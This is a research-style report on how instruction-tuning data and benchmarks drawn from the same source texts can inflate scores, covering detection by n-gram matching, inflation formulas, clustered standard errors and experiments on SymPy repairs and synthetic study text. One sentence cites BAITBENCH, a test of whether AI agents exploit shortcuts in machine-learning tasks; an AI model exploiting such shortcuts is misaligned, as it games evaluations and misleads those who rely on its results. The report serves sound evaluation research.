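# When instruction-tuning data and a benchmark are drawn from the same source texts

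## How one set of texts ends up in both training data and tests

Source overlap means that a language model's training data and its test questions come from the same underlying texts. For instance, a model may be trained to summarise an encyclopedia article and later be given a reading test about that article. This training may raise the model's score even though no test question has leaked. A small and uneven body of research examines whether it does, and by how much.

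In pre-training, a language model is trained on a very large body of text, much of it from the web. Instruction tuning then trains it further on many tasks written as instructions with answers, such as "summarise this article" or "say whether this statement is true". Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) published 1,616 such tasks, with about five million instances, in *Super-NaturalInstructions*. They encouraged their 88 contributors to reuse existing public datasets and the by-products of making them, such as the paraphrases and quality ratings that paid online workers produce while building a question-answering dataset.

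A single dataset can supply several tasks. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021), the paper on the tuned model T0, lists prompts for HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a description. One prompt has the model give the ending, as HellaSwag's makers intended, while another has it identify the topic from part of the same description.

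A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with agreed answers. An item is one question with its input (often a passage to read) and its correct answer. Scores compare models fairly only if the models have not trained on the items, and researchers call a breach of that condition contamination. An item might appear in the training data whole, in part, or once among 1.4 trillion words and word pieces. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* that it is not obvious which of these gives a model an unfair advantage.

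### One article, one test question, three training tasks

In an invented example, an encyclopedia article describes a lighthouse at Skarn Point. According to the article, the harbour board built the granite tower in 1871, after the steamer Orla struck the reef, and the last keeper left in 1984. A benchmark maker copies this passage and writes the question "When did Skarn Point lose its last keeper?", with 1984 as the answer.

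Someone else uses the same article for three tasks in a tuning dataset. A summary task pairs the article with the line "Granite lighthouse of 1871, without a keeper since 1984". A question-writing task supplies the paragraph and the word "granite", and the target output is "What is the tower at Skarn Point made of?" A true/false task supplies the paragraph and the claim that the tower already stood when the Orla struck the reef, and the correct answer is "false". Each task trains the model on the passage it will read in the test, and the summary contains the answer to the test question, although none of the tasks repeats the question itself.

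In the lighthouse example, the article is the source document and the encyclopedia is the source corpus, the collection of texts, images or code that supplies a dataset's material. Item overlap means that a test item, or a near copy of it, appears in the training data. Source overlap means that training data and test items come from the same source document, or more loosely from the same corpus, whether or not any item recurs. The lighthouse data have source overlap at the document level but no item overlap.

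Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish the two by asking whether holding the benchmark back would have prevented the exposure. It would have if a test item got out in any form, but not in the case of the lighthouse article, which was public before the benchmark existed. Their own example is a private clinical genomics benchmark written from published case reports, which ordinary web crawls already contain. They found no earlier label for this problem, although "raw text contamination" comes close. Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *NLP Evaluation in trouble*, use that term for a model's exposure to a dataset's original text before annotation. They take Wikipedia as their example because it is commonly used both as training text and as a source of new datasets.

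Researchers disagree on whether source overlap counts as contamination. *Benchmark Data Contamination of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, includes content on the same topic or from the same source as the benchmark in the mildest of its four levels of contamination. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) defines contamination broadly, as any leaked signal for the correct answer to at least one test example, but then treats contaminated text as derived from the test set. A source article does not fit that description, because the test set is derived from the article. *IronLLM* (2026), a report on compact language models, excludes related but independently written examples from its contamination count.

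Whether this overlap is a problem depends largely on what the test is claimed to measure. If the lighthouse question tests factual knowledge, learning the date from the article is a legitimate way to prepare. If it tests reading comprehension, a model that recalls 1984 without using the passage gets the answer right without demonstrating that ability. Angulo and colleagues therefore define prior access as contamination only when it lets a system achieve the score by some means other than the claimed ability.

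Published evaluations rarely give readers enough information to judge whether a test shares source texts with training data. In the same study, two outside coders examined what 38 documents (model reports from developers, benchmark papers and third-party evaluations) disclosed. Both coders found that none dealt fully with the source material behind its test items, though they often disagreed on the study's other questions. Only about a fifth of the 19 benchmark papers mentioned the source material.

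### From a copied item to a familiar task

The usual way to find overlap is to look for n-gram matches, which are runs of n consecutive words, often 8 or 13, that occur in both the training data and a test item. Developers apply different rules to these matches. According to *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (Li, Guerin and Lin, 2023), GPT-3's developers counted a single shared 13-word run as overlap, while PaLM's required 70% of an item's 8-word runs to appear in the training data. Such rules can catch more or less depending on how closely the training text matches the test item.

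The overlap is closest when the training data contains the exact test item, with the lighthouse paragraph, the keeper question and "1984" together. This might happen because someone uploaded the benchmark to a public website. Any n-gram rule that compares the full item should find the match.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes input contamination, where only the input of a test item appears in the training data, from input-and-label contamination, where the correct answer (the label) appears as well. A model can memorise the pair if both are present, but it can at most grow familiar with the text if it sees only the input. Li and colleagues searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for six multiple-choice benchmarks and found that most leaked items appeared with their answers. For HellaSwag, 1,201 of 10,042 items appeared with the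 answer and 46 without it.

The distinction is harder to apply to reading tests because their input has two parts. Dodge and colleagues searched C4, a filtered web crawl of 156 billion tokens (words and punctuation marks), for exact copies of inputs from QNLI, a Wikipedia-based test in which a model decides whether a sentence answers a question. They found 53.6% of the sentences and 1.8% of the questions. Since the sentences come from Wikipedia and only the questions come from the benchmark, most of this is source overlap that shows up as input contamination, which would not be visible if the two parts were reported as a single figure.

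The lighthouse item's passage is also in the training data, while its question is not. Whether a filter flags the item depends on which part the filter compares. The question is only eight words long, so a filter that looks for 13-word matches in the question alone can't flag it. Questions this short are normal. They average 6.5 tokens in *QuAC* (Choi, He and colleagues, 2018), a set of question-and-answer conversations about Wikipedia text, and 8.9 in *BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019), a set of yes/no questions. A filter that also compares passages will flag the item if the article is in the training data. GPT-3's developers flagged over 90% of the items in three benchmarks with Wikipedia passages.

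Searching for shorter runs of matching text helps detect overlap. Singh and colleagues compared matching rules on 13 benchmarks and seven models and found that requiring runs longer than 8 tokens misses real cases. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a set of open models, describes a filter that looks for 8-word runs and removes training documents that score above a threshold. A training document gets a lower score under this filter if it contains just the question and not the rest of the item.

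A paraphrased item such as "In what year did the final keeper leave the lighthouse at Skarn Point?" asks for the same fact as the original but shares only a two-word run with it, the place name. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for programming problems equivalent to benchmark problems but worded differently. They then ran standard filters over the pairs they had confirmed, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them. Training text can also convey a tested fact without sharing any wording with the test. *DCR* (2025) gives the example of a test sentence naming Donald Trump as the 47th US president and a training sentence reporting that Kamala Harris lost the 2024 election.

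Angulo and colleagues class a paraphrase as a leaked item, reasoning that keeping the test secret would have prevented it. That reasoning works for a reworded test question, but less well for one of the pairs published by Spiesberger and colleagues, two routines for flattening a nested list. This is a common programming exercise, so whoever wrote the training copy could have done so without seeing the benchmark.

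In the central case of source overlap, the training data and the test contain different questions about the same document, as with the question-writing and true/false tasks about Skarn Point. Published data contain real examples. *Know What You Don't Know* (2018), which introduced version 2.0 of the Wikipedia reading test SQuAD, describes paragraphs that each come with both answerable and unanswerable questions. *Harvesting Paragraph-Level Question-Answer Pairs from Wikipedia* (2018) describes a system trained on SQuAD and then run over the 10,000 top-ranking Wikipedia articles to produce a million new question-answer pairs. SQuAD's own articles also came from a top 10,000. Tuning a model on the million pairs could therefore train it on SQuAD's test articles, with new questions, unless someone removed those articles first. An n-gram filter can detect this overlap only by matching the passage,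 so it fails if the test gives its questions without a passage, as a quiz does.

The training data and the benchmark may contain different documents from the same corpus, such as articles about two lighthouses that both run from builder to date to last keeper. The documents may have no sentence in common but still share a style, a layout and the kinds of facts they give. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) presents a method that estimates from a model's behaviour whether a dataset was in its training data. Datasets that were in the training data score near 100%. Some that were not still reach 60%, which the paper attributes to related text: models trained on the Pile, a corpus with two large book collections, respond to another book-like dataset as partly familiar. The paper adds that n-gram checks cannot capture this kind of relationship.

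The most distant case is the same task on unrelated text, such as questions that ask for a date in a recipe or a tax form. This report uses "task familiarity" to mean skill that comes from practising a kind of task or an answer format, whatever the text. No word-matching filter can detect it, and few developers would want one to, since general skill is the purpose of tuning. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) notes that its tuning pool includes two datasets that exercise the multi-step reasoning one of its benchmarks requires, and calls such relatedness expected. Its audit of 6,072,160 examples from 309 tasks looks for exact copies, 13-word runs and paraphrases of individual items, but does not check which source documents the examples came from.

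When a model improves after tuning on same-source data, it may have learned the content of the source texts, but the main alternative explanation is that it has become familiar with the task. A summary task about Skarn Point, for example, gives the model practice in summarising as well as knowledge of Skarn Point. One way to separate the two effects is to compare the model's results on seen items, whose source document was in the training data, with its results on unseen items of the same format, whose source document was not.

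### Benchmarks and the collections behind them

Many well-known benchmarks take their texts from a handful of collections. Wikipedia supplies the passages for QuAC, BoolQ, the original *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) and *DROP* (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019), which tests counting and arithmetic over text. In biomedicine, *PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) draws on PubMed, a search engine for research articles, and *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) describes BioASQ, a yearly competition whose question-answering task requires text fragments from scientific articles. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) combines how-to articles with video captions. *The LAMBADA dataset* (2016) tests whether a model can predict a missing word in a passage of fiction, and *SWE-bench* (2023) tests whether it can fix reported problems in software.

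| Benchmark | Source corpus | Material the makers used | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Wikipedia | 536 articles from the top-ranked 10,000 | Rajpurkar and colleagues |
| QuAC | Wikipedia | 8,854 sections, chiefly from articles about people | Choi and colleagues |
| DROP | Wikipedia | About 7,000 passages, many on American football or history | Dua and colleagues |
| BoolQ | Wikipedia | A paragraph for each of 16,000 Google queries | Clark and colleagues |
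| PubMedQA | PubMed | Abstracts, minus their conclusions | Jin and colleagues |
| BioASQ | Biomedical articles, the literature PubMed covers | Text fragments that answer a question | *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* |
| HellaSwag | WikiHow and ActivityNet captions | 45,000 and 25,000 contexts | Zellers and colleagues |
| LAMBADA | Novels | 10,022 passages from 2,663 books | *The LAMBADA dataset* |
| SWE-bench | GitHub | 2,294 problems from 12 Python repositories | *SWE-bench* |

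Image benchmarks follow the same pattern, but draw on archives of hospital slides and photograph sets such as COCO instead of Wikipedia. Some benchmarks in the table no longer distinguish between the strongest models. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) cites a 2026 OpenAI post on why SWE-bench Verified, a hand-checked subset of 500 problems, no longer measures frontier coding ability.

Training sets draw on these collections too. *SWE-Factory* (2025) lists two sets of GitHub-style coding tasks for training, SWE-Gym with 2,438 tasks and SWE-smith with over 50,000 from 128 repositories. *SWAG* (2018), the predecessor of HellaSwag, has 73,000 training questions that come partly from the same ActivityNet captions. Despite the shared captions, when Zellers and colleagues trained the language model BERT-Large on SWAG and tested it on HellaSwag, it scored only 34.6%, compared with 25% for guessing.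 However, they had picked HellaSwag's wrong endings specifically to fool BERT, so the result is weak evidence about other pairs of datasets.

PubMedQA is the clearest example of a source document containing the answer to a test question. Each question is the title of a research article or a close adaptation of one. The model receives the abstract without its conclusion and must answer yes, no or maybe. The full abstract on PubMed includes the conclusion, which usually states the answer. Jin and colleagues built their own baseline on BioBERT, which had already been trained on PubMed abstracts, possibly including some of those conclusions. Their best version reached 68.1%, against 78.0% for a single human, so any such exposure was not enough to bring the model close to human performance.

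### Why the same collections recur

One reason the same texts end up in both training data and tests is that dataset makers can republish them without negotiating for permission. Wikipedia's licence lets anyone copy and adapt its text, and much of the code on GitHub carries an open-source licence.

Dataset makers need a large collection of source texts because they discard most of what they find. Jin and colleagues started with over 25 million references in PubMed. About 760,000 of the articles had a question as their title, and about 120,000 of those had an abstract in labelled sections, which let the team extract the conclusion automatically.

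These collections also come with annotations that other people have already made. Medical librarians tag PubMed abstracts by subject. ActivityNet attaches an activity label to each caption, and HellaSwag used those labels to set aside whole categories for testing. On GitHub, a reported problem often links to the change that fixed it and to the tests that check the fix.

Selecting for quality narrows the choice of articles further, which makes datasets much more likely to overlap. For SQuAD, Rajpurkar and colleagues ranked English Wikipedia articles by internal links and sampled 536 from the top 10,000. Choi and colleagues required at least 100 incoming links. If a second team sampled 500 articles at random from the same 10,000 that SQuAD used, it would pick on average 500 × 536 / 10,000, or about 27, of SQuAD's articles. If both teams had sampled from all of English Wikipedia, which has more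 than five million articles, the expected number would be about 0.05.

Benchmark makers guard against this within their own datasets by using a source-held-out split, in which no source document or corpus appears in both the training and test sets. SQuAD is split by article and LAMBADA by novel. DROP and QuAC are split more finely, by passage and by section, so parts of one Wikipedia article could still end up in both training and test sets.

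A split like this constrains only the team that made it, so anyone else can write new tasks about SQuAD's test articles and add them to a tuning collection. Wang and colleagues went further than most by dropping every training task that came from the same dataset as a test task, which left 757 training tasks for their English evaluation. However, their rule only checks whether tasks share a dataset, and two datasets with different names can use the same Wikipedia article.

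## Why familiar source texts could raise a score, and by how much

Training on a document could help a model answer later questions about it in several ways. Some should help mainly when the passage is not in the prompt, and others even when it is.

### What a model could carry over from a document

The model may remember the facts. If tuning on the Skarn Point article teaches a model that the last keeper left in 1984, it can answer the keeper question without the article. But training on a text does not guarantee that a model can answer questions about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small language models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, tuned them on questions about half the people and tested them on the other half. When each person had one biography, the models could reproduce it almost perfectly but answered 9.7% of the test questions correctly.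 When each person had five biographies, with different wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6%.

The difference came from what the models had linked each fact to. Allen-Zhu and Li fitted simple classifiers to the models' internal states to find where in a biography a person's employer became predictable. With one biography per person, the employer became predictable only immediately before its name appeared. With five varied biographies, it became predictable as soon as the model had read the person's name, the only part of the biography that a question provides. Several tuning tasks about one article also restate its facts in different words, so they may have the same effect as the extra biographies.

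Results on real articles are less extreme. *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 2 on Wikipedia articles about films of 2023, most of whose content was new to the model, by asking questions without supplying the text. The smaller version of the model answered 9.5% correctly at first, 27.6% after repeated training on the articles, and 30.3% after further tuning on questions about other films. The original model answered 72.2% correctly when the article was in the prompt.

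Stored facts should therefore matter most in a quiz without passages. When the test supplies the passage, a competent reader gets most answers from it, and memory can help only with the rest. The 28 points missed in the film test overstate even that room for improvement, because exact-match marking probably rejected some correct answers over their wording. Consistent with this, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports high overlap but no gain on SQuAD, which supplies its passages. However, it also reports virtually no gain on Natural Questions, a set of search queries that developers often pose without a passage.

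The output a tuning task asks for probably matters too. Developers often train a model to produce only the answer, not the input text, as Jiang and colleagues did with their question-answer pairs. In that case, the Skarn Point summary trains the model to write "1984", whereas the true/false task trains it only to write "false".

Facts learned in one format often fail to carry over to another. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tracked 230 simple facts, such as the capitals of countries, across 105 checkpoints from the training of Olmo 3. They tested each fact in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true/false. In 47.9% of the cases they could test, a fact the model could retrieve in one format was unavailable in another format it had mastered. If the model stored each fact once for all purposes, the fact should have been available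 in both.

Facts that the model could produce itself carried over to most other formats in 40% to 90% of cases, against 3% to 42% for facts it could only recognise among options or judge true or false. The summary should therefore help more with the keeper question than the true/false task does, although Elhelo and colleagues observed a training run and didn't test tuning data. The gap between formats may also be narrower in models that reason before answering, since models that could reason step by step lost less accuracy when the team disabled the components that one format relied on.

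The effect of training on a text can also fade. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) inserted benchmark questions four times each into the training data of OLMo-7B, which raised its scores by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain was gone. Instruction tuning comes near the end of training, so less new text follows that could weaken the effect. However, the experiment used exact copies of test questions in pre-training, and the effect of source documents in tuning data may fade at a different rate.

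A model can also learn which answers are likely without learning the fact itself. The Skarn Point article names only one ship, so a model may associate the place with the Orla and give that name in answer to any question about a ship there. If most lighthouse articles give a building date between 1850 and 1900, a guess in that range will often be close. In Allen-Zhu and Li's data, guessing the most common answer worked fairly well for the city where a person worked, because many of the companies were in New York. Such associations improve a model's guesses when there is no passage, and can still help it choose between two ships or two dates in the text when there is one.

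Familiarity with the genre does not depend on any one document. Practice on PubMed abstracts teaches a model what a hazard ratio is and where the main result usually appears. This should help on tests that supply the passage, as much with abstracts the model has never seen as with those it has, so comparing the two would not reveal this benefit. Wording can matter even more when a benchmark takes the most probable of several endings as the model's answer. Singh and colleagues suspect that on HellaSwag and a similar test, unrelated training text can raise a correct ending's probability just by containing some of the same words.

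Tasks about one document may also share annotations. Suppose annotators marked the sentence in the lighthouse article that answers each question. One tuning task asks the model to point to that sentence, and the benchmark later asks for the answer. The model can learn from the first task where to look, so the training could help even when the test supplies the article. This kind of sharing is close to item overlap. Bordt and colleagues found that all the common benchmarks contain near-duplicate questions or questions whose text answers another question, in some cases because the makers had used one document several times. After filtering these out, they trained a model heavily on some of the remaining questions. It scored 42.2% on 10,000 others from the same seven benchmarks, against 41.9% for a model that had trained on none. In that experiment, with small models, practice with the genre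 and the format brought no detectable gain.

Finally, source material can carry marks of its origin that a model learns to associate with particular answers. Laboratories stain tissue before examining it, and each laboratory's dyes and scanner give its slides a characteristic colour. If one hospital contributed mostly cancer cases to an archive, a model could learn to link that hospital's colour with cancer. It would then do well on test slides from the same hospital without having learned much about cells. A publisher's standard phrases could have the same effect in text. Including the passage or image in the question does not prevent this, because the mark is part of it. The mark raises a score only if origin correlates with the correct answer, and does so in the same way in the training data and the test.

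### From a share of items to points of score

Suppose that a share p of the test items come from documents in a model's training data, and that having seen the document adds d percentage points to accuracy on those items. If the model would otherwise score a, it now scores

p(a + d) + (1 − p)a = a + pd.

The score is therefore p times d points too high. If two models have equal ability and d is 6 for both, a model with p of 0.9 gains 5.4 points and a model with p of 0.1 gains 0.6, so the first appears 4.8 points better. If p were 0.9 for both, each score would be 5.4 points too high, but the comparison would be fair.

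Under this formula, the inflation depends heavily on the choice of documents. A team that samples 500 articles at random from the same top 10,000 that supplied SQuAD would cover about 5% of SQuAD's articles. If d is 6, the inflation is 0.3 points, too little to notice. A team that writes questions about all 10,000 would bring p close to 1 and the inflation close to 6 points.

Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, examined shared and unequal score inflation from copied test items. They ranked 47 public models on the original questions of four benchmarks and again on paraphrases of them. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.997. In a simulation, the order changed appreciably only when half the models had an advantage of about 16 points on half the items. But the sample ranged from small models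 to very large ones, and two models with close scores could change places over a much smaller difference.

Their method also largely fails to detect source overlap. A paraphrase of the keeper question is still about Skarn Point, so a model that learned the date from the article does better on both versions, and the gain cancels out. Xiao and Cheng also tried newly generated questions instead of paraphrases. The overall correlation dropped slightly to 0.972, which they consider consistent with the extra noise from using a different set of questions. On HellaSwag alone, the correlation was 0.862.

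### Seen items may also be easier

Finding p takes a search of the training data, but d is harder to measure. A common approach, which Singh and colleagues use, is to subtract the score on unseen items from the score on the whole test. If S is the accuracy on seen items and U the accuracy on unseen ones, the result is

pS + (1 − p)U − U = p(S − U).

This equals pd only if the two groups of items are equally hard, and they may well not be. Dataset makers favour well-known articles, which are more likely to appear in someone else's tuning data and may also have easier questions. Singh and colleagues warn that a search for overlap can end up selecting easy items, and they describe their own estimates as correlational. When Li and colleagues compared more than 20 models on items with and without matches in web data, most did better on the matched items in HellaSwag and in ARC, a set of school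 science questions. On other benchmarks, whether models did better or worse on matched items depended on the benchmark and the model.

A model that has seen none of the source documents can show how much of the gap comes from difficulty. Suppose that a tuned model scores 80% on seen items and 70% on unseen ones, while an unexposed model scores 66% and 62% on the same two groups. The second model's gap of 4 points cannot come from exposure. Subtracting it from the first model's gap of 10 gives a difference of differences:

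d = (80 − 70) − (66 − 62) = 6.

The correction for harder paraphrases can be large. On HellaSwag, Xiao and Cheng found that base models without deliberate contamination scored about 21 points lower on paraphrased questions than on the originals, because paraphrasing had made the questions harder. The gap was just as large in models trained on the test questions. After subtracting the base model's gap, they estimated an average effect across the four benchmarks of 18.7 points for models trained on the test questions and −1.2 points for two models trained only on the official training questions.

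The method assumes that without exposure, both models would show the same gap between the two groups of items. This assumption can fail when one model is much better than the other. Suppose that an unexposed model scores 60% on the easier, seen items and 40% on the unseen ones. A stronger model has seen the sources but gained nothing from them, and it has six times the odds of answering any item correctly. It scores 90% and 80%. Its gap is 10 points instead of 20, so the difference of differences is −10 points when the true effect is zero. The gap shrinks because the stronger model has little room to improve on the easy items. Singh and colleagues offer the same explanation for the smaller gains of larger Llama models on four benchmarks where those models already scored well.

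Near the bottom of the scale, the calculation instead overstates the effect of exposure. If the unexposed model scores 20% on the seen items and 10% on the unseen items, a model with four times the odds of answering each item correctly scores 50% and 31%. The calculation then shows a 9-point gain that has nothing to do with exposure. A researcher can reduce the problem by choosing two models with similar scores on the unseen items, or by comparing odds instead of percentages.

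Suitable unexposed models can be hard to find. Xiao and Cheng first looked for models older than each benchmark, but their set of 12 models had none for 9 of the 11 benchmarks. A larger set of 69 had only a few, all old and weak. The estimated effect on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, changed sign depending on how they weighted the items. Source overlap makes the search harder because a model older than the benchmark may still have trained on the Wikipedia articles behind it. The subtraction then removes part of the effect it should measure. The cleanest comparison is therefore with another copy of the same base model, tuned on different documents.

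### Twenty questions about one article

Even a sound estimate of d may be much less precise than the number of questions suggests. If an article is difficult or its topic is obscure, a model tends to do badly on all the questions about it, so twenty questions about one article tell a researcher less than twenty questions about twenty articles. The design effect measures this loss. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, credits the formula to the statistician Kish:

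design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r.

Here m is the number of questions per article, and r is the correlation between scores on two questions about the same article. With 1,000 questions on 50 articles, m is 20. If r is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, and the test has the precision of about 345 independent questions. For a model that scores 70%, the usual formula gives a standard error of 1.45 points. Multiplying that by the square root of 2.9 gives the correct figure, about 2.5 points.

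Some real tests have a larger design effect. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) adapts clustered standard errors from the social sciences. The method starts with the ordinary squared standard error and adds a term for every pair of questions that share a passage. The term is positive when the model does better than average on both questions or worse on both. Clustering raised the standard error on DROP from 0.44 to 1.34 points, which implies a design effect of about 9. On RACE-H, a reading test from school English exams, the standard error rose only from 0.46 to 0.51.

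Grouping matters even more when researchers compare seen and unseen items, because exposure applies to whole articles. Suppose that 25 of the 50 articles are in the training data and the model does 6 points better on questions about them. If the analysis treats the 1,000 questions as independent, the standard error of the difference is 2.9 points, and the result is barely significant by the usual test. Including the design effect raises the standard error to 4.9 points, and a difference of 6 could then easily be chance. To reduce the standard error much, researchers would need to add articles, because more questions about the same 50 would reduce it only slightly.

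A difference of differences can recover some of this precision. Both models answer the same questions, so a researcher can subtract one model's score from the other's on each question, then compare the average difference on seen and unseen articles. Under Miller's formula for paired comparisons, pairing halves the variance of the difference between two models' average scores if the models have equal standard errors and their scores have a correlation of 0.5. The calculation must still group the questions by article.

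Clustered standard errors are unreliable when there are few groups, and they tend to be too small. *GYROval* cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model scores, instead repeatedly redraws whole groups of questions at random and measures how much the score varies. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that standard confidence intervals fail on small benchmarks with grouped questions, and recommends a Bayesian model in which accuracy varies by passage.

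The same grouping can spoil a split between training and test data. If a team sets aside a random fifth of the 1,000 questions for testing, almost every test question will have others about the same article in the training set, which makes p practically 1. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of whether AI agents exploit shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, cites a survey by Kapoor and Narayanan that found this to be one of the most common kinds of leakage in the fields they examined. Grouped cross-validation avoids this leakage by repeating a source-held-out split until each group of articles has been the test set once.

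### Separating the source from the task

None of these corrections separates the effect of knowing the source texts from the effect of practicing the task. To separate them, a researcher could tune four copies of one base model on equal amounts of data, varying the documents and the task across the copies. No training set would contain a test question. The scores below are invented.

| Training documents | Same task as the test | Different task |
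|---|---|---|
| The test's source articles | New questions about the articles: 72% | Summaries of the articles: 64% |
| Other articles | Questions about the other articles: 66% | Summaries of the other articles: 61% |

In this example, the source articles add 6 points when the model practises answering questions and 3 when it practises summarising. Question practice adds 8 points with the source articles and 5 without them. Researchers who trained only the 72% and 61% models would find an 11-point gain but could not tell how much of it came from the articles.

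*GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents learn from experience with business tasks, faces a related difficulty because its training and test tasks share one business environment. An agent may improve just by reusing a template if the training tasks demonstrate the test procedure directly, but if they are unrelated to the test, a lack of improvement doesn't show whether the agent can learn. *GDPevo* therefore specifies in advance which knowledge should carry over and what changes in the test.

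The source and the task probably interact, as they do in the table. Allen-Zhu and Li repeated their one-biography experiment but mixed questions about half the people into training from the start. Accuracy on the other half, whose biographies but not questions were in the training data, was 86.6%, compared with 9.7% when the questions came afterwards. Jiang and colleagues found a smaller difference of the same kind with film articles, 39.4% against 30.3%. A study that uses only summaries, or adds the documents at a different stage, could therefore find a much smaller source effect than one that mixes documents and questions.

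Random assignment would also remove the problem of difficulty. A researcher could randomly split the test's source articles into two halves and tune one copy of the model on each. Suppose the first copy scores 78% on questions about its own half and 70% on the other, while the second scores 76% on its own half and 72% on the other. On each half, the copy tuned on those articles leads by 6 points. Both copies answered the same questions, so neither difference can come from one half being easier.

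The choice of "other articles" determines what the source effect includes. If they also come from Wikipedia, all four models are trained on its style and the comparison measures only what the particular articles add, whereas if they come from news sites, the source effect also includes the benefit of training on Wikipedia's style. Adding a third row to the table, so that one set of other articles comes from the same corpus and another from a different one, would show how much the style and the particular articles each contribute.

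## Experiments that add other tasks from the same source

None of the experiments below used the full four-way design, which varies both the source documents and the task. The closest match is a software engineering study that kept the task the same and changed the source.

### One repository against a hundred

Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, trained two copies of a small coding model, Qwen 2.5 Coder Instruct 7B, to fix bugs in Python programs. They trained one copy on 700 fixes in SymPy, a symbolic mathematics library and one of the 12 repositories behind SWE-bench, and the other on 700 fixes from 100 other repositories. They then tested both on 22 SymPy issues from SWE-bench Verified. The copy trained on SymPy resolved 21.2% of the issues, and the other resolved 13.6%.

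A program created the faults for training by making random changes of 13 kinds to SymPy's functions and classes, such as deleting a loop, swapping the two branches of a condition or turning a plus sign into a minus. It then ran SymPy's tests and kept a change only if it made a passing test fail. This gave 1,276 faulty versions of the library. A language model wrote a bug report for each one, and a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tried to repair them. The 700 training examples are step-by-step records of successful repairs.

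These examples should not contain the fixes for the 22 test issues, because the issues all date from after 1 January 2022 and the team used a version of SymPy from just before then. An issue could concern a fault that this version already had, but then the model trained on the faulty code, not the fix.

Both copies started from the same model and were trained on the same number of examples, made by the same method. Some exposure to the test remained, but it affected both copies. The base model's pre-training data may have included SymPy's later fixes from GitHub. The prompts for the language model that wrote the bug reports also included problem statements from SWE-bench Verified as examples of style, so a little of the test's wording could have reached the training data.

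The comparison may understate how much training on SymPy helped, because the SymPy copy did better on SymPy despite having less varied training data. When the team trained models on 700 repairs from 4, 25, 50 or 100 repositories, scores on SWE-bench Verified rose with the number of repositories. A third copy, trained on 700 repairs from one unrelated repository, would have shown how much the lack of variety lowers scores.

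Twenty-two issues are too few to establish a difference between the two copies. Each issue is worth 4.5 points, so a single run cannot produce a score of 21.2%. The paper does not give the number of runs for this test, but the scores match three runs of 22 issues, with 14 successes in 66 attempts for the SymPy copy and 9 for the other. On average, the SymPy copy therefore resolved fewer than two extra issues per run. Repeated runs reduce the noise within each issue but add no new issues. If the two results came from separate samples of 22 issues, the difference of 7.6 points would have a standard error of about 11 points. Because both copies tried the same issues, the standard error is probably lower, perhaps 8 points. At that level of noise, a difference of this size would need about 100 issues to reach twice its standard error.

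The team also tried SymPy training as a second stage. SWE-agent-LM-32B, a larger model already trained on 5,016 repairs from other repositories, resolved 33.3% of the 22 issues. After further training on the 700 SymPy repairs, it resolved 42.4%. This comparison is less controlled, because the model without SymPy training received no extra examples. It also uses the same 22 issues, so it doesn't independently support the first result.

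A plausible explanation for the gains is that the models learned how SymPy's code is organized. More than half of the larger model's failures on SWE-bench Verified were runs that hit a limit on steps or cost, and many of these ended before the model had edited any of the program's code. A model that has learned which file handles integrals would waste fewer steps. Such familiarity helps programmers who work on SymPy, but it is not evidence of skill with unfamiliar code.

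The experiment covers half of the four-way design, because both copies were trained on the test's own task. Training on a different SymPy task, such as writing documentation, would show whether the benefit depends on repair training.

### Study material written from a test's own articles

Research on teaching facts to language models offers larger samples. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) used QuALITY, a reading test with 4,609 multiple-choice questions about 265 articles and short books. They wanted a model to answer the questions from memory, given only the title and author of each text.

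Their method, EntiGraph, has GPT-4 list the people, places and concepts in an article and then describe how pairs and triples of them are related. If an article connects a lighthouse keeper with a harbour board on one page and the board with a shipwreck on another, the generated text can connect the keeper with the shipwreck directly. The generated text presents the article's facts in many combinations without adding new ones. The team generated 455 million tokens from 1.3 million tokens of source text.

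Llama 3 8B answered 39.5% of the questions before this training and 56.2% after it. Each doubling of the generated text added roughly the same number of points. Training on the original articles instead lowered the model's accuracy, and training on paraphrases raised it much more slowly. *Physics of Language Models* found a similar contrast between training on a single biography of each invented person and training on varied ones. *EntiGraph* extends the finding to real articles and to questions that often require more than looking up a name.

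GPT-4's general knowledge can hardly explain the result, because GPT-4 answered only 51.3% of the questions without the articles. However, the team did not train a model on EntiGraph text about other articles, so some of the gain could come from training on GPT-4's prose in general. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) presents the same experiment, with the same model and articles, so it isn't a replication.

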